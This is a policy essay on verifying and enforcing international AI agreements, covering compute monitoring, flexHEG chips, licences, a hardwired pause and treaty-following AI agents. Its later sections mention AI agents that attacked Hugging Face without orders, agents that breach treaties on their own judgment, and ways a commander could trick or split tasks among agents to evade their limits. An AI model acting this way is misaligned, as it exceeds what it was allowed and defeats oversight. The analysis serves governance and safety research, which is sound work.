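Inspectors need to measure how much work the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes power sensors and *network taps*, which intercept the data passing between chips. Inspectors could compare the readings with the company's records. Suppose the readings indicate that a data centre worked for 100 million chip-hours, and the company's records, once checked, explain 97 million. At the speed in the earlier example, the other 3 million chip-hours amount to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or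 0.4 per cent of the limit. Inspectors do not need to know what the company did with those hours, but they must add up the gaps across sites, because 200 gaps of this size would reach 86 per cent of the limit.

The total number of unexplained operations could trigger a clause directly, since the treaty could state how many count as a breach. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade both the sensors and the taps until researchers make substantial progress.

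Inspectors also need to check the company's records. They could repeat part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. An honest company might fail this test because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles of this kind to reproducing a finished model's answers exactly, and think engineers could remove all six by fairly simple means. Detecting records that a company has designed to pass a partial check is harder and remains an open research problem.

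Companies will also want to protect their secrets during these checks. *Confidential computing*, a security feature of recent AI chips, lets both sides approve a program and run it on private data, revealing only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a version with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Negotiators of an agreement between those two countries would have to assume that such attacks would happen.

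Whistleblowers can reveal work that no sensor covers. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready", although their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The US financial regulator, which Scher suggests as a model, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed claims. For the same reason, a whistleblower's report should trigger an inspection but never a penalty.

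Limits on AI research would depend heavily on evidence of this kind. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check compliance, including interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Scher also cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two well-known models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and knows of no way to find every cluster that small worldwide.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Use in an automatic clause |
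|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What each party claims to own | Under a year | Direct, if a declaration is missing or late |
| Chip location checks | Whether a declared chip is roughly where it should be | Two to four years | Direct, once the keys are secure |
| Inspection of declared sites | How many chips are there | Now, with access | Direct, for the count |
| Satellites | Where a large undeclared site might be | Now, above about 10 megawatts | Opens an inquiry |
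| Power sensors and network taps | How much computing the records leave unexplained | Open to circumvention without more research | Opens an inquiry now; possibly direct later |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the records are genuine | Open to circumvention without more research | Opens an inquiry now; possibly direct later |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | That secret work may exist | Now, with uncertain results | Opens an inquiry |

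A treaty signed soon could therefore attach automatic effects to missing declarations and chip counts, but hardly to what the chips had computed. Its drafters might do better to cap the number of chips each party owns. As Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors would then only have to check for undeclared clusters, and could ignore how the declared ones were used. The cap would also restrict every company that wanted more chips for harmless work.

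### Gan's shrinking window

How quickly verification has to work depends on how quickly a cheater could catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this for a pause in AI development in which the follower is six months behind the leading country and secretly carries on.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader. In the main example, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

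*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*,

where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If diffusion initially adds 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research and *δ* is about 0.13, *T* is 12 months.

During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles research speed, so the research speed available to a cheater doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause catches up in 5.74 months.

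Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*). This equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32 per cent, so monitoring deters cheating if the chance of catching it in time is higher than that.

In the model, monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of *m* per month while someone is cheating. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383. For a 12-month window, that requires an *m* of about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average, and a shorter window requires a higher rate.

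Each country must also gain at least as much from the pause as the monitoring costs it. Gan sets that cost at 27*m*, where *m* is the monitoring rate. A country gains 1.5 by keeping to the pause instead of racing, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window that works is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Would both countries pay for it? |
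|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it. The agreement could last until month 31.8 of the planned 36 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if it cost twice as much.

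Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost rather than estimating them. The payoffs assume lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario from which Gan takes several other figures. With that scenario's risks, the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach by joining such a dangerous race.

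The result also depends on who the rivals are. The main example fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, the agreement could end at month 12.4. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader, and gets no help from diffusion would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting.

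That the window will shrink is more certain than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth in computing during the pause. If the treaty also stopped both sides from adding chips, the window would stop shrinking for as long as they complied. This is another reason to count chips, which is also the job inspectors are best equipped to do.

A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating a worse choice than complying on average, but a country that cheats would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, even with a 12-month window, governments would need a monitoring rate of 0.19, about three and a half times the highest rate that either would accept in Gan's example. Governments that care mainly about the worst outcome might therefore refuse an agreement that is workable under the model.

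### A time budget for the response

In Gan's model, the complying country responds to a breach by restarting its own programme. This suits an automatic clause because it does not require the cheater's cooperation. The treaty only has to release the complying country from the pause, much as the naval escalator released parties from their limits.

Even so, someone has to detect the breach, establish it, perhaps hear an appeal, and restart the work. The budget below is a rough illustration in days. It assumes monthly checks at declared sites and, more speculatively, six months to find a hidden one. It allows 30 days for a finding, slightly fewer than the 37 between OpenAI's discovery that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face and the independent reports on the attack. A council has four months to decide on a response, far less than the 454 days the IAEA's Board took to report Iran. The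 appeal gets 30 days, a third of the WTO's deadline.

| Stage | Declared site, council decides | Declared site, automatic clause | Hidden site, council decides | Hidden site, automatic clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 30 | 180 | 180 |
| Finding | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Decision to respond | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Appeal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Execution | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Total days | 224 | 104 | 374 | 254 |
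| Total months | 7.4 | 3.4 | 12.3 | 8.4 |

For a declared site, the automatic clause leaves time to spare even at month 24, when the follower needs 5.74 months to catch up, but the council would be too slow from about month 17. For a hidden site, the council would be too slow from the first day of the pause, and the automatic clause would be too slow from about month 13.

Detection in Gan's model is random, so each day of delay after it reduces the number of findings that come early enough to be useful. With a one-month delay, the agreement stops working at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and with a two-month delay it stops at month 10.9. In the budget, the automatic clause takes 74 days after detection, so the agreement would work until about month 9, but with the council's extra four months it would never work.

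The drafters could save more time by letting the complying country restart during the appeal, which would extend the agreement to about month 13. But restarting takes 14 days and the appeal takes 30, so if the appeal succeeded, that country would already have trained for about 16 days in response to a breach that never happened, and it would keep what it had learned. It would be safer to let the country prepare its data centres during the appeal but not start training. Execution would then overlap with the appeal, leaving a delay of about two months.

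An automatic clause mainly shortens the political decision between the finding and the response. Meters that report continuously could also shorten detection at declared sites, and on-chip enforcement could shorten execution, but neither would help much with an undeclared site. Six months may be an optimistic estimate for finding one. At the lowest monitoring rate that deters cheating at the start of Gan's pause, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months.

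## Treaty terms carried out by chips and AI agents

A treaty can set the penalty for a breach in advance and still depend on an official to switch off the computers. Two proposals would remove the need for that official. One would build the treaty's rules into AI chips, so a forbidden training run stops automatically. The other would train AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to refuse orders that break a treaty.

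Neither would save much time at a declared site, where execution took only 14 of the 104 days in the earlier budget. They are attractive because they make refusal harder. A minister who does not want to halt a company's run can ignore the inspectors' certificate, but cannot restart a chip that has locked itself.

### How a flexHEG chip works

The most fully described chip design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides it into two main parts. A *guarantee processor* is a small extra processor that checks the work passing through the AI chip against agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* surrounds the hardware so that the owner cannot disconnect the guarantee processor or feed it false data.

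In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor can check the chip's work without relying on the chip's reports.

To enforce a limit on a training run, the guarantee processors have to exchange encrypted messages and add up the operations counted on all the chips involved. A fixed limit on each chip would not be enough. In the earlier example, 500,000 chips shared a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2 × 10²¹ each. If every chip stopped at 2 × 10²¹, a company with a million chips could train a model with twice the permitted computation. The running total also has to be transferred when a company moves a partly trained model to other chips.

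If the chips only report, the enclosure can be simpler. It only needs to show marks of tampering that an inspector would find later, because a government that wants to be believed will not risk being caught with thousands of damaged chips. If the chips must block forbidden work, marks won't stop an owner who openly breaks the enclosure and starts training. The enclosure must therefore permanently disable the chip when opened, for example by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

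Governments would also worry about backdoors, hidden ways for the designer to spy on or control the chip. Petrie and Aarne want an open design that any country's experts can examine. Their companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests that for governments that trust each other very little, each chip could have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

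### Reports, rules and licences

The same hardware could support very different treaties. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which chips produce evidence, agreements in which chips enforce a common set of rules, and arrangements in which someone can withhold permission to use a chip:

| Type of agreement | What the chips do | What remains for people to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Report whether the work kept to the agreed limits, but never stop it | Whether to comply, and how to respond to a breach |
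| Ruleset | Stop work that breaks the rules stored on the chip | What the rules are and when to change them |
| Discretionary enforcement | Run only while a key-holder permits it | Whether to grant or renew permission |

A ruleset is the closest of these to a fully automatic clause, because the chip both determines whether a rule has been broken and carries out the consequence. But it works only for rules that a chip can check. A chip can count operations, but the harm from malicious use often depends on what someone does with the results. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip would have difficulty detecting that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. They suggest prohibiting some kinds of training and requiring developers of other powerful models to share test results, which people would then have to judge.

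Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips, even though a government cannot drop chip-enforced rules overnight. If a report shows that one side is cheating, the other can abandon the limits at once, so a side gains little by cheating first.

To illustrate the model with numbers, suppose a state values the existing balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If the first state to cheat wins 75 per cent of the races that avoid catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. Compliance becomes the better choice if that risk is above about 11 per cent. If quick reports cut the cheater's chance of winning to 60 per cent, cheating is worth only 0.9, so compliance is better even with no risk of catastrophe.

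A ruleset could stop a complying country from answering a breach by restarting its own programme, as in Gan's model. If its rival trained a model on hidden chips that never had guarantee processors, the complying country would still need the rival's signature to change the rules on its own chips. If it waited for the rules to expire, the chips might lock altogether. The treaty could give the joint inspectorate a key to release a country's chips after the other side's breach, but the release would then depend on the inspectors' finding, and both governments would want to control the key.

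A ruleset would be the safer choice if someone who broke the limits could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone could respond to a report. Aarne and Petrie did not find such rapid damage plausible in April 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so negotiators should check that judgement again.

### Licences that lapse and rules that need signatures

A chip licence is a message that lets the chip keep working for a set time or a set number of operations. It carries a digital signature, a code that the chip can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If no new licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one scheme that would leave the chip with 1 per cent of its normal performance.

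Under this system, the chips stop unless someone signs a licence, so nobody has to order a shutdown. As with snapback, this reverses the default of an ordinary penalty, which applies only if someone imposes it. A government that wants to protect an accused company has to get a licence signed, because the chips will stop if the decision is delayed.

The length of the licence determines how much computing a cheater can do before the licence lapses. If the company in the earlier example received a 90-day licence on the first day of its run, it would pass the limit on the 58th day and could continue for another 32, finishing with about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 14-day licences, the overrun would be at most about a quarter of the limit, but the company would need 26 renewals a year, and a political dispute or technical fault could disrupt any of them.

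A licence that expires after a set number of operations avoids part of this problem. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits spread across a chip each count down an allowance. Ten thousand of them would use less than 1 per cent of the transistors in Nvidia's H100. But lawful work would also use up the allowance, so someone would have to keep topping it up.

Rules need a similar system of signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a small group of major states or blocs, known as approvers, must all sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, so that nobody can keep using an old one. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current version. With three approvers, say the United States, China and the EU, the arrangement would look like this:

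| Decision | Signatures needed | Who can block it | What happens if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | Three | Any one approver | The old rules continue until they expire |
| Extend the old rules | Two | Any two approvers | The chips lock when the rules expire |
| License a country's chips, if any approver may do so | One | Only all three together | That country's chips stop |

Two of the three could threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless the third gave them something they wanted. A treaty between only the United States and China would be worse, because a majority would require both governments, and either could stop the AI industry in both countries by refusing to sign an extension. A government that is falling behind might want to do this. Aarne and Petrie note that some people could welcome such a veto, since AI development would then need the consent of every approver.

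Letting one signature extend the rules would remove that threat but make cheating easier. After agreeing to stricter rules, a government could secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips, which could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key in a device that numbers every signature and cannot produce two conflicting ones, but they leave the details to future research.

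Another remedy is to have chips fall back on a permanent *baseline ruleset* after expiry, which would allow small computations and perhaps models already approved as safe. A government that refused to sign could then hold up new research but not shut down ordinary services. This protection is sensible, although Aarne and Petrie expect it to be too difficult for early versions.

The rules could also be designed so that updates only ever loosen them. Owners would install an update only if it allowed them to do more, so nobody would have to force it on them. This matches governments' general preference for limits that loosen automatically. The design would suit a treaty that began with a near-ban on large training runs and later made exceptions, but it could not tighten the limits if a new danger were discovered. Owners could also decline an update that repaired a security flaw.

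### Mistakes, tampering and abuse

Chips will sometimes stop when they should not. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms as a design goal but do not claim to have met it. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly detecting tampering, the company with 500,000 chips would lose about 29 during its 58-day run and could easily replace them. But a faulty rule update or a missed licence renewal could stop all 500,000 on the same day.

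The penalty should therefore match the kind of error. Destroying a chip may be reasonable when someone has opened the enclosure, but a chip that has merely lost its licence should slow down or pause so that the owner can recover it. The treaty must also specify what happens when a required signatory does not respond, which Ansari says existing designs leave open.

Chips are much harder to secure against a determined government than against a company, because a government can study captured chips for years, interfere with factories, and pressure the engineers who hold the keys. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of commercial processors, and so thinks the standard should be evidence of tampering, comparable to what the IAEA seeks in nuclear plants, instead of an unbreakable chip. That standard is realistic, but it supports reporting much better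 than enforcement, because evidence that a rival has disabled the controls on its chips will not stop it from using them.

The most dangerous case is a secret method of bypassing the restrictions on many chips at once. A government that had one could refuse to sign any new rules and train freely while everyone else stayed restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make a ruleset unacceptable to major states.

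A government could also claim that it had lost a shipment of chips and then install them at a secret site. Under an agreement based only on reports, its rival would have to decide whether to believe the claim. Licences help because the key-holders can refuse to renew them for the missing chips, and an honest government has no reason to object.

But whoever can disable missing chips can probably disable others. A government might withhold licences during a trade dispute, or from a company that supports the opposition. Ansari rates remote disablement as technically in need of research and politically speculative, because many states would see it as a threat to their sovereignty. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip stops would reduce this danger, but it would also let a cheater's ally keep the cheater's chips running.

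### How long the chips would take to arrive

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods of governing AI by how close they are to use. The ones that an automatic clause needs most are the least ready:

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Checking chip locations by software | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development |
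| Off-switches and chip licences | Requires research and development |
| Training that several governments must approve with their keys | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, with one to four years to change all the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. By that estimate, if manufacturers had begun in December 2026, they would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034, after the design goal of deployment by 2027.

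The estimate also assumes that companies keep buying chips at the recent pace, because old chips become obsolete as new ones outnumber and outperform them. If a treaty capped the number of chips, as one relying on chip counts might, the older, unprotected chips would stay important for longer. The parties would then have to pay owners to retire those chips or keep inspectors beside them.

Faster methods offer less protection. Engineers could add a guarantee processor to existing equipment, perhaps by replacing the part that connects a chip to the network, but an owner could remove it more easily than one inside the chip. Engineers could also change the *firmware*, the basic software that runs a chip, so that existing chips need occasional permission to keep running. Petrie and Aarne warn that firmware is not fully resistant to physical attack. This approach might be good enough for a government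 supervising its own companies, or for a short pause during which inspectors are present, but neither side should rely on it alone for its security.

### The hardwired pause

An October 2026 proposal avoids much of this machinery by restricting what new chips can do. More than two dozen researchers at universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford suggested a *hardwired pause* of about ten years in training frontier models. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training and instead make chips for *inference*, which is running a finished model to answer questions.

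Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the authors, told Nautilus that training needs certain operations that an inference-only chip would restrict. Someone could own many such chips and still be unable to train a new frontier model efficiently. Chipmakers could also limit the chips to running approved models.

The strictest version wires a single model into the chip. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites an existing chip from the company Taalas that does this with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, and runs at up to 17,000 tokens a second by the vendor's figures. The chip maker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. Such chips are a poor investment when a better model appears every few months, but a pause would make them more attractive, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la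 IA de vanguardia* ("How a pause in frontier AI development could work").

Building the limit into new chips is simpler than an automatic penalty. Nobody has to detect a breach, certify it or renew a licence, because the hardware is bad at the forbidden task, and no key-holder can abuse it. But if testers find a dangerous flaw in a model after a factory has wired it into a million chips, the owners might have to replace the chips to correct it. Companies could also keep making approved models more capable by improving the software around them, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate.

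Existing chips are the plan's main weakness. It calls for registering them, checking that nobody is training on them, and phasing them out as inference-only chips replace them. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that training Astra had probably taken more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which is difficult to disguise as ordinary business. But the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. If a government hid 1 per cent of them, and they were as fast as those in the earlier example, it could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about 145 days. The register would have to be very accurate, and better algorithms would make a given number of missing chips more dangerous each year.

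The plan's best chance of working comes from the chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company. A few governments could therefore restrict production without watching every data centre. The English version of the article, published by Mint, also proposes internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Those sites would be useful, but a party leaving the treaty could seize any on its territory, and a larger site would give it more chips.

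The paper concedes that developers of today's leading models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. It also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance. Holliday thought political will might be the hardest part. The hardwired pause would make the agreement difficult to break, but it does little to explain why the two governments would sign it.

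### Agents that turn down unlawful orders

Chips can enforce limits on computing, but many treaty rules concern what a government does with a finished AI model. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* proposes training AI agents to apply such rules themselves while otherwise obeying their government. It calls the treaty they follow an *AI-guiding treaty*.

Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would work through several steps:

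1. It looks for parts of the goal or plan that might conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers what the provision could reasonably mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults whatever other sources the treaty allows, such as an arbiter's past rulings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with a level of "acceptable legal risk" that the treaty might set.
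5. It goes ahead if the risk is low enough. Otherwise, it declines and looks for a lawful alternative.

A full legal analysis of every action would be slow and expensive. Agents could instead reuse saved reasoning from similar cases, consult specialised legal agents, or investigate only when an action's legality seems doubtful.

The limit on breach risk per decision is hard to set because a government's agents would make so many decisions. If they made 10,000 a month with an average breach risk of 0.5 per cent, they would break the treaty about 50 times a month, even if every agent stayed within its limit. A treaty would need a much lower limit for serious acts, or a cap on the total risk across all decisions.

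An agent trained on a treaty's text would apply it directly, which gives the proposal an advantage over ordinary treaty duties. An American court might not enforce a treaty without an act of Congress, as in *Medellín*. The article suggests that direct application could often be appropriate even in countries where treaties need legislation, but the officials who run the agent might still be free under national law to replace it.

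Treaty-following agents could also protect a government from unauthorized treaty breaches by its own software. An agent designed to serve its government but not to follow the law might break a treaty because it judged that the government would benefit. Other states would struggle to distinguish this from a deliberate breach by the government. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them, and the article argues that agents without legal constraints would be less likely to do either.

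The article acknowledges that current agents are not reliable enough. In the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, AI-written arguments submitted anonymously received average to superior scores, but judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In another test, models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary law but did not use that method themselves. Newer models may make fewer legal errors, but a more capable agent could also produce a more convincing excuse for what its government wants. Training an agent to please its users makes this more likely.

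More fundamentally, companies cannot yet guarantee that an agent will obey any set of rules, including the company's own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no orders to do so. Until developers can prevent that kind of behaviour, adding a treaty to an agent's instructions gives other governments little assurance.

### Who answers for an agent, and who tells it what the treaty means

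If an AI agent breaks a treaty, its government should not be able to escape responsibility by blaming the software. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 and which courts widely treat as customary law. A state is responsible for the acts of its official bodies and of others that exercise government authority, even if they exceed their instructions, and their intentions are in principle irrelevant. But the drafters had people in mind, so a government could argue that an autonomous agent was neither an official nor anyone else whose acts it was responsible for.

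*Treaty-Following AI* considers several ways to close this gap. States could write a new liability treaty for AI, like the one for space objects, but that would be slow. They could give agents legal personality under international law, but that would widen the gap by separating the agent from the government that deployed it. They could also make agents legal persons under national law and treat them as state bodies. The article favors a more modest reading of the existing rules, under which an agent's acts count as the acts of the state that deploys it. This is the best choice, and a new treaty could remove most of the doubt by stating this in one sentence.

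The treaty should state expressly which AI agents it covers. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent might reason that the treaty binds states and does not apply to it, because it is neither a state nor an official.

The article proposes two complementary ways for agents to interpret a treaty. They could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governments already accept, or the treaty could set special rules and appoint an arbiter whose decisions the agents must follow. The general rules require no new negotiation, but two governments' agents could apply them in good faith and reach different answers. Reading the treaty in different languages might be enough to cause this; in *Percheman*, the Spanish text changed the outcome.

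An arbiter could settle such a difference for every agent at once, but the arbiter's appointment would need protection from the kind of blockage that stopped the WTO's appeals. Agents can handle a far longer text than human officials can, so negotiators could deal with many cases in advance, even individual military bases or undersea cables. A longer text might contain more contradictions, though.

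### An unclear order during a crisis

Suppose a treaty forbids each party's AI agents from attacking "critical civilian infrastructure". During a naval stand-off, a commander orders an agent to cut a rival fleet's link to the shore. The link passes through a telephone exchange that also serves a coastal city, and the treaty doesn't mention shared facilities. The agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that the attack would breach the treaty. Its limit for that risk is 10 per cent, so it declines the order.

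The commander can easily evade this. If he tells the agent that the city has a second exchange, the estimate might fall to 8 per cent, and the agent may be unable to check whether this is true. He could also split the operation among five agents that do not know about each other. If each agent's task carried an independent 5 per cent risk of a breach, all five would accept, but the chance of at least one breach would be about 23 per cent. Or he could give the order to a human officer instead.

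An arbiter could not decide the question before the fleet moved. The treaty could instead require the agent, in doubtful cases, to refer the order to a named official for written approval. This would not prevent a breach, but it would stop a government from claiming later that nobody had made the decision. It would also fit the understanding Bessent described, that humans should be involved in military decisions. However, each side would fear that the other's agents were acting while its own waited for an answer.

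The agent must also have a way to determine whether the treaty still applies. If the rival attacks first, the commander will want the agent released from its limits, and the rival will deny having attacked. If a government can release its own agents by declaring the treaty suspended, its commitment is weak. If it needs outside permission, its agents could remain restrained while the rival's agents acted without limits. Training an agent to follow a treaty does not settle who decides whether the treaty still applies.

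### A second set of agents

A government could use treaty-following agents in public and secretly run others without the restriction. The treaty might cover only agents in named roles, all agents that the state runs, or every agent on its territory. If it covered only named roles, officials could send forbidden work to another department. A rule for every agent on the territory would include those run by private companies, and compliance would be almost impossible to check without access to the companies' computers.

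Inspectors would have to confirm which model was running and with what instructions, and that nobody changed either after the inspection. FlexHEG chips might eventually provide that evidence, so the proposal for agents partly depends on the proposal for chips. The agent proposal also faces a harder detection problem. A hundred chips in a shipping container would need about 790 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the earlier speed, too long for a forbidden training run, but they could run copies of a finished agent immediately.

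A government could also use the treaty to hide its responsibility for a cyberattack carried out by secret agents. It could open its declared agents to inspection, show that they all would have refused the order, and suggest that someone else was to blame. Investigators already struggle to trace such attacks. The other parties should therefore treat an inspection of declared agents as evidence about those agents only.

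### Keeping the mechanism in place

Both proposals move political decisions to an earlier date, and neither removes the need to repeat them:

| Decision | Chips | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Governments choose a limit that a chip can check | Governments agree on a text, a risk level and perhaps an arbiter |
| Installing it | Manufacturers change their designs, and governments register or retire older chips | Each government trains its agents and lets others test them |
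| Applying it | Automatic for a fixed limit; a licence still depends on its key-holder | Automatic if the text is clear and the agent has the right facts |
| Keeping it installed | Approvers keep signing, and factories keep making restricted chips | Each new model receives the same training and testing |

Treaty terms built into chips are harder to put in place but also harder to abandon. A country that wanted to leave could resume making unrestricted chips, but no state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced ones, and new factories take years to build. That delay would probably let its rivals notice in time to respond, without relying on anyone's honesty. They would have less time if the government had hidden old chips or learned to unlock new ones.

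A government could abandon treaty-following agents in an afternoon by loading a different model, and other states might not find out until the new agents did something forbidden. Compliance could also lapse without a deliberate plan to leave the treaty. Developers replace their models every few months, and each time someone has to insist on training the new one to follow the treaty, which may make it slower or less useful. An official who found the old agent's refusals inconvenient could leave that step out.

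## Who interprets the treaty in a crisis

Chips and AI agents apply a rule as people wrote it, so someone still has to decide what the rule means when a case does not fit the wording. Under an ordinary treaty, governments argue about how to respond to a suspected breach, and a government that prefers to do nothing can acknowledge the breach and vote against a penalty. When the penalty is automatic, a government that opposes it has to deny that the breach occurred.

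When a government dislikes a finding, its officials will dispute the facts, the wording or the authority of whoever made it, as Iran, Russia and China did over the snapback of UN sanctions. They may be sincere, since people look harder for weak points in an argument when they dislike its conclusion, and treaty language usually has some.

### What the Vienna Convention asks for

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the general rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. Interpreters must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and their later conduct if it shows such an agreement. If the parties intended a term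 to have a special meaning, that meaning prevails.

Article 32 lets the reader use other material, chiefly the record of the negotiations, to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or produces an absurd result.

Every clause, however automatic, is subject to the rules of treaty interpretation. Dörr and Schmalenbach's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012) explains that nobody can apply a legal rule without first deciding what it covers.

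The imaginary treaty suspends any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. A company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, tests it for a month, then resumes from the saved model and uses another 6 × 10²⁶. The company says these are two lawful runs, but the rival government counts them as one run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the limit. Engineers often call each continuous job a run, which supports the company's reading. The treaty's purpose is to limit how powerful models become, which supports the rival's. If both governments have let other companies resume training in this way, that practice also supports the company. The negotiating record might show that the parties dropped a proposal to add linked runs together, but the company's side will argue that they rejected the idea, and the rival will argue that they thought it too obvious to write down.

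A good lawyer could work out what the treaty means in a day or two, but neither government would have to accept that reading. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never given it, so an AI treaty between them would need its own clause sending disputes to a court.

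The court is also slow. Mexico's case about Medellín and the other prisoners took nearly 15 months, which is quick by the court's standards. Emergency orders come faster. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine asked, but Russia ignored the order. At the speed in the earlier examples, the company would pass the combined limit on the 24th day of its second stage and finish on the 35th, so a court would have 11 days to act.

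Lawyers are wary of negotiating histories, which Dörr and Schmalenbach report are usually seen as "often incomplete and misleading". Governments keep their own notes, and the most important bargains often happen in conversations that nobody writes down.

### Resolution 1441 and "no automaticity"

The dispute over whether the UN had authorised the 2003 invasion of Iraq centred on a resolution that every member of the Security Council had approved four months earlier. In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council had authorised force to drive Iraqi forces out and restore peace in the area (Resolution 678). The 1991 ceasefire terms (Resolution 687) required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

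On 8 November 2002, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1441*. It declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply under stricter inspections.

Several Security Council members said that the resolution would not start a war by itself. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force (UN Security Council, *4644th meeting*, 2002). The British and French ambassadors also said that it contained no automaticity, as did China, France and Russia in their *Joint statement* (Zhang, Lévitte and Lavrov, 2002).

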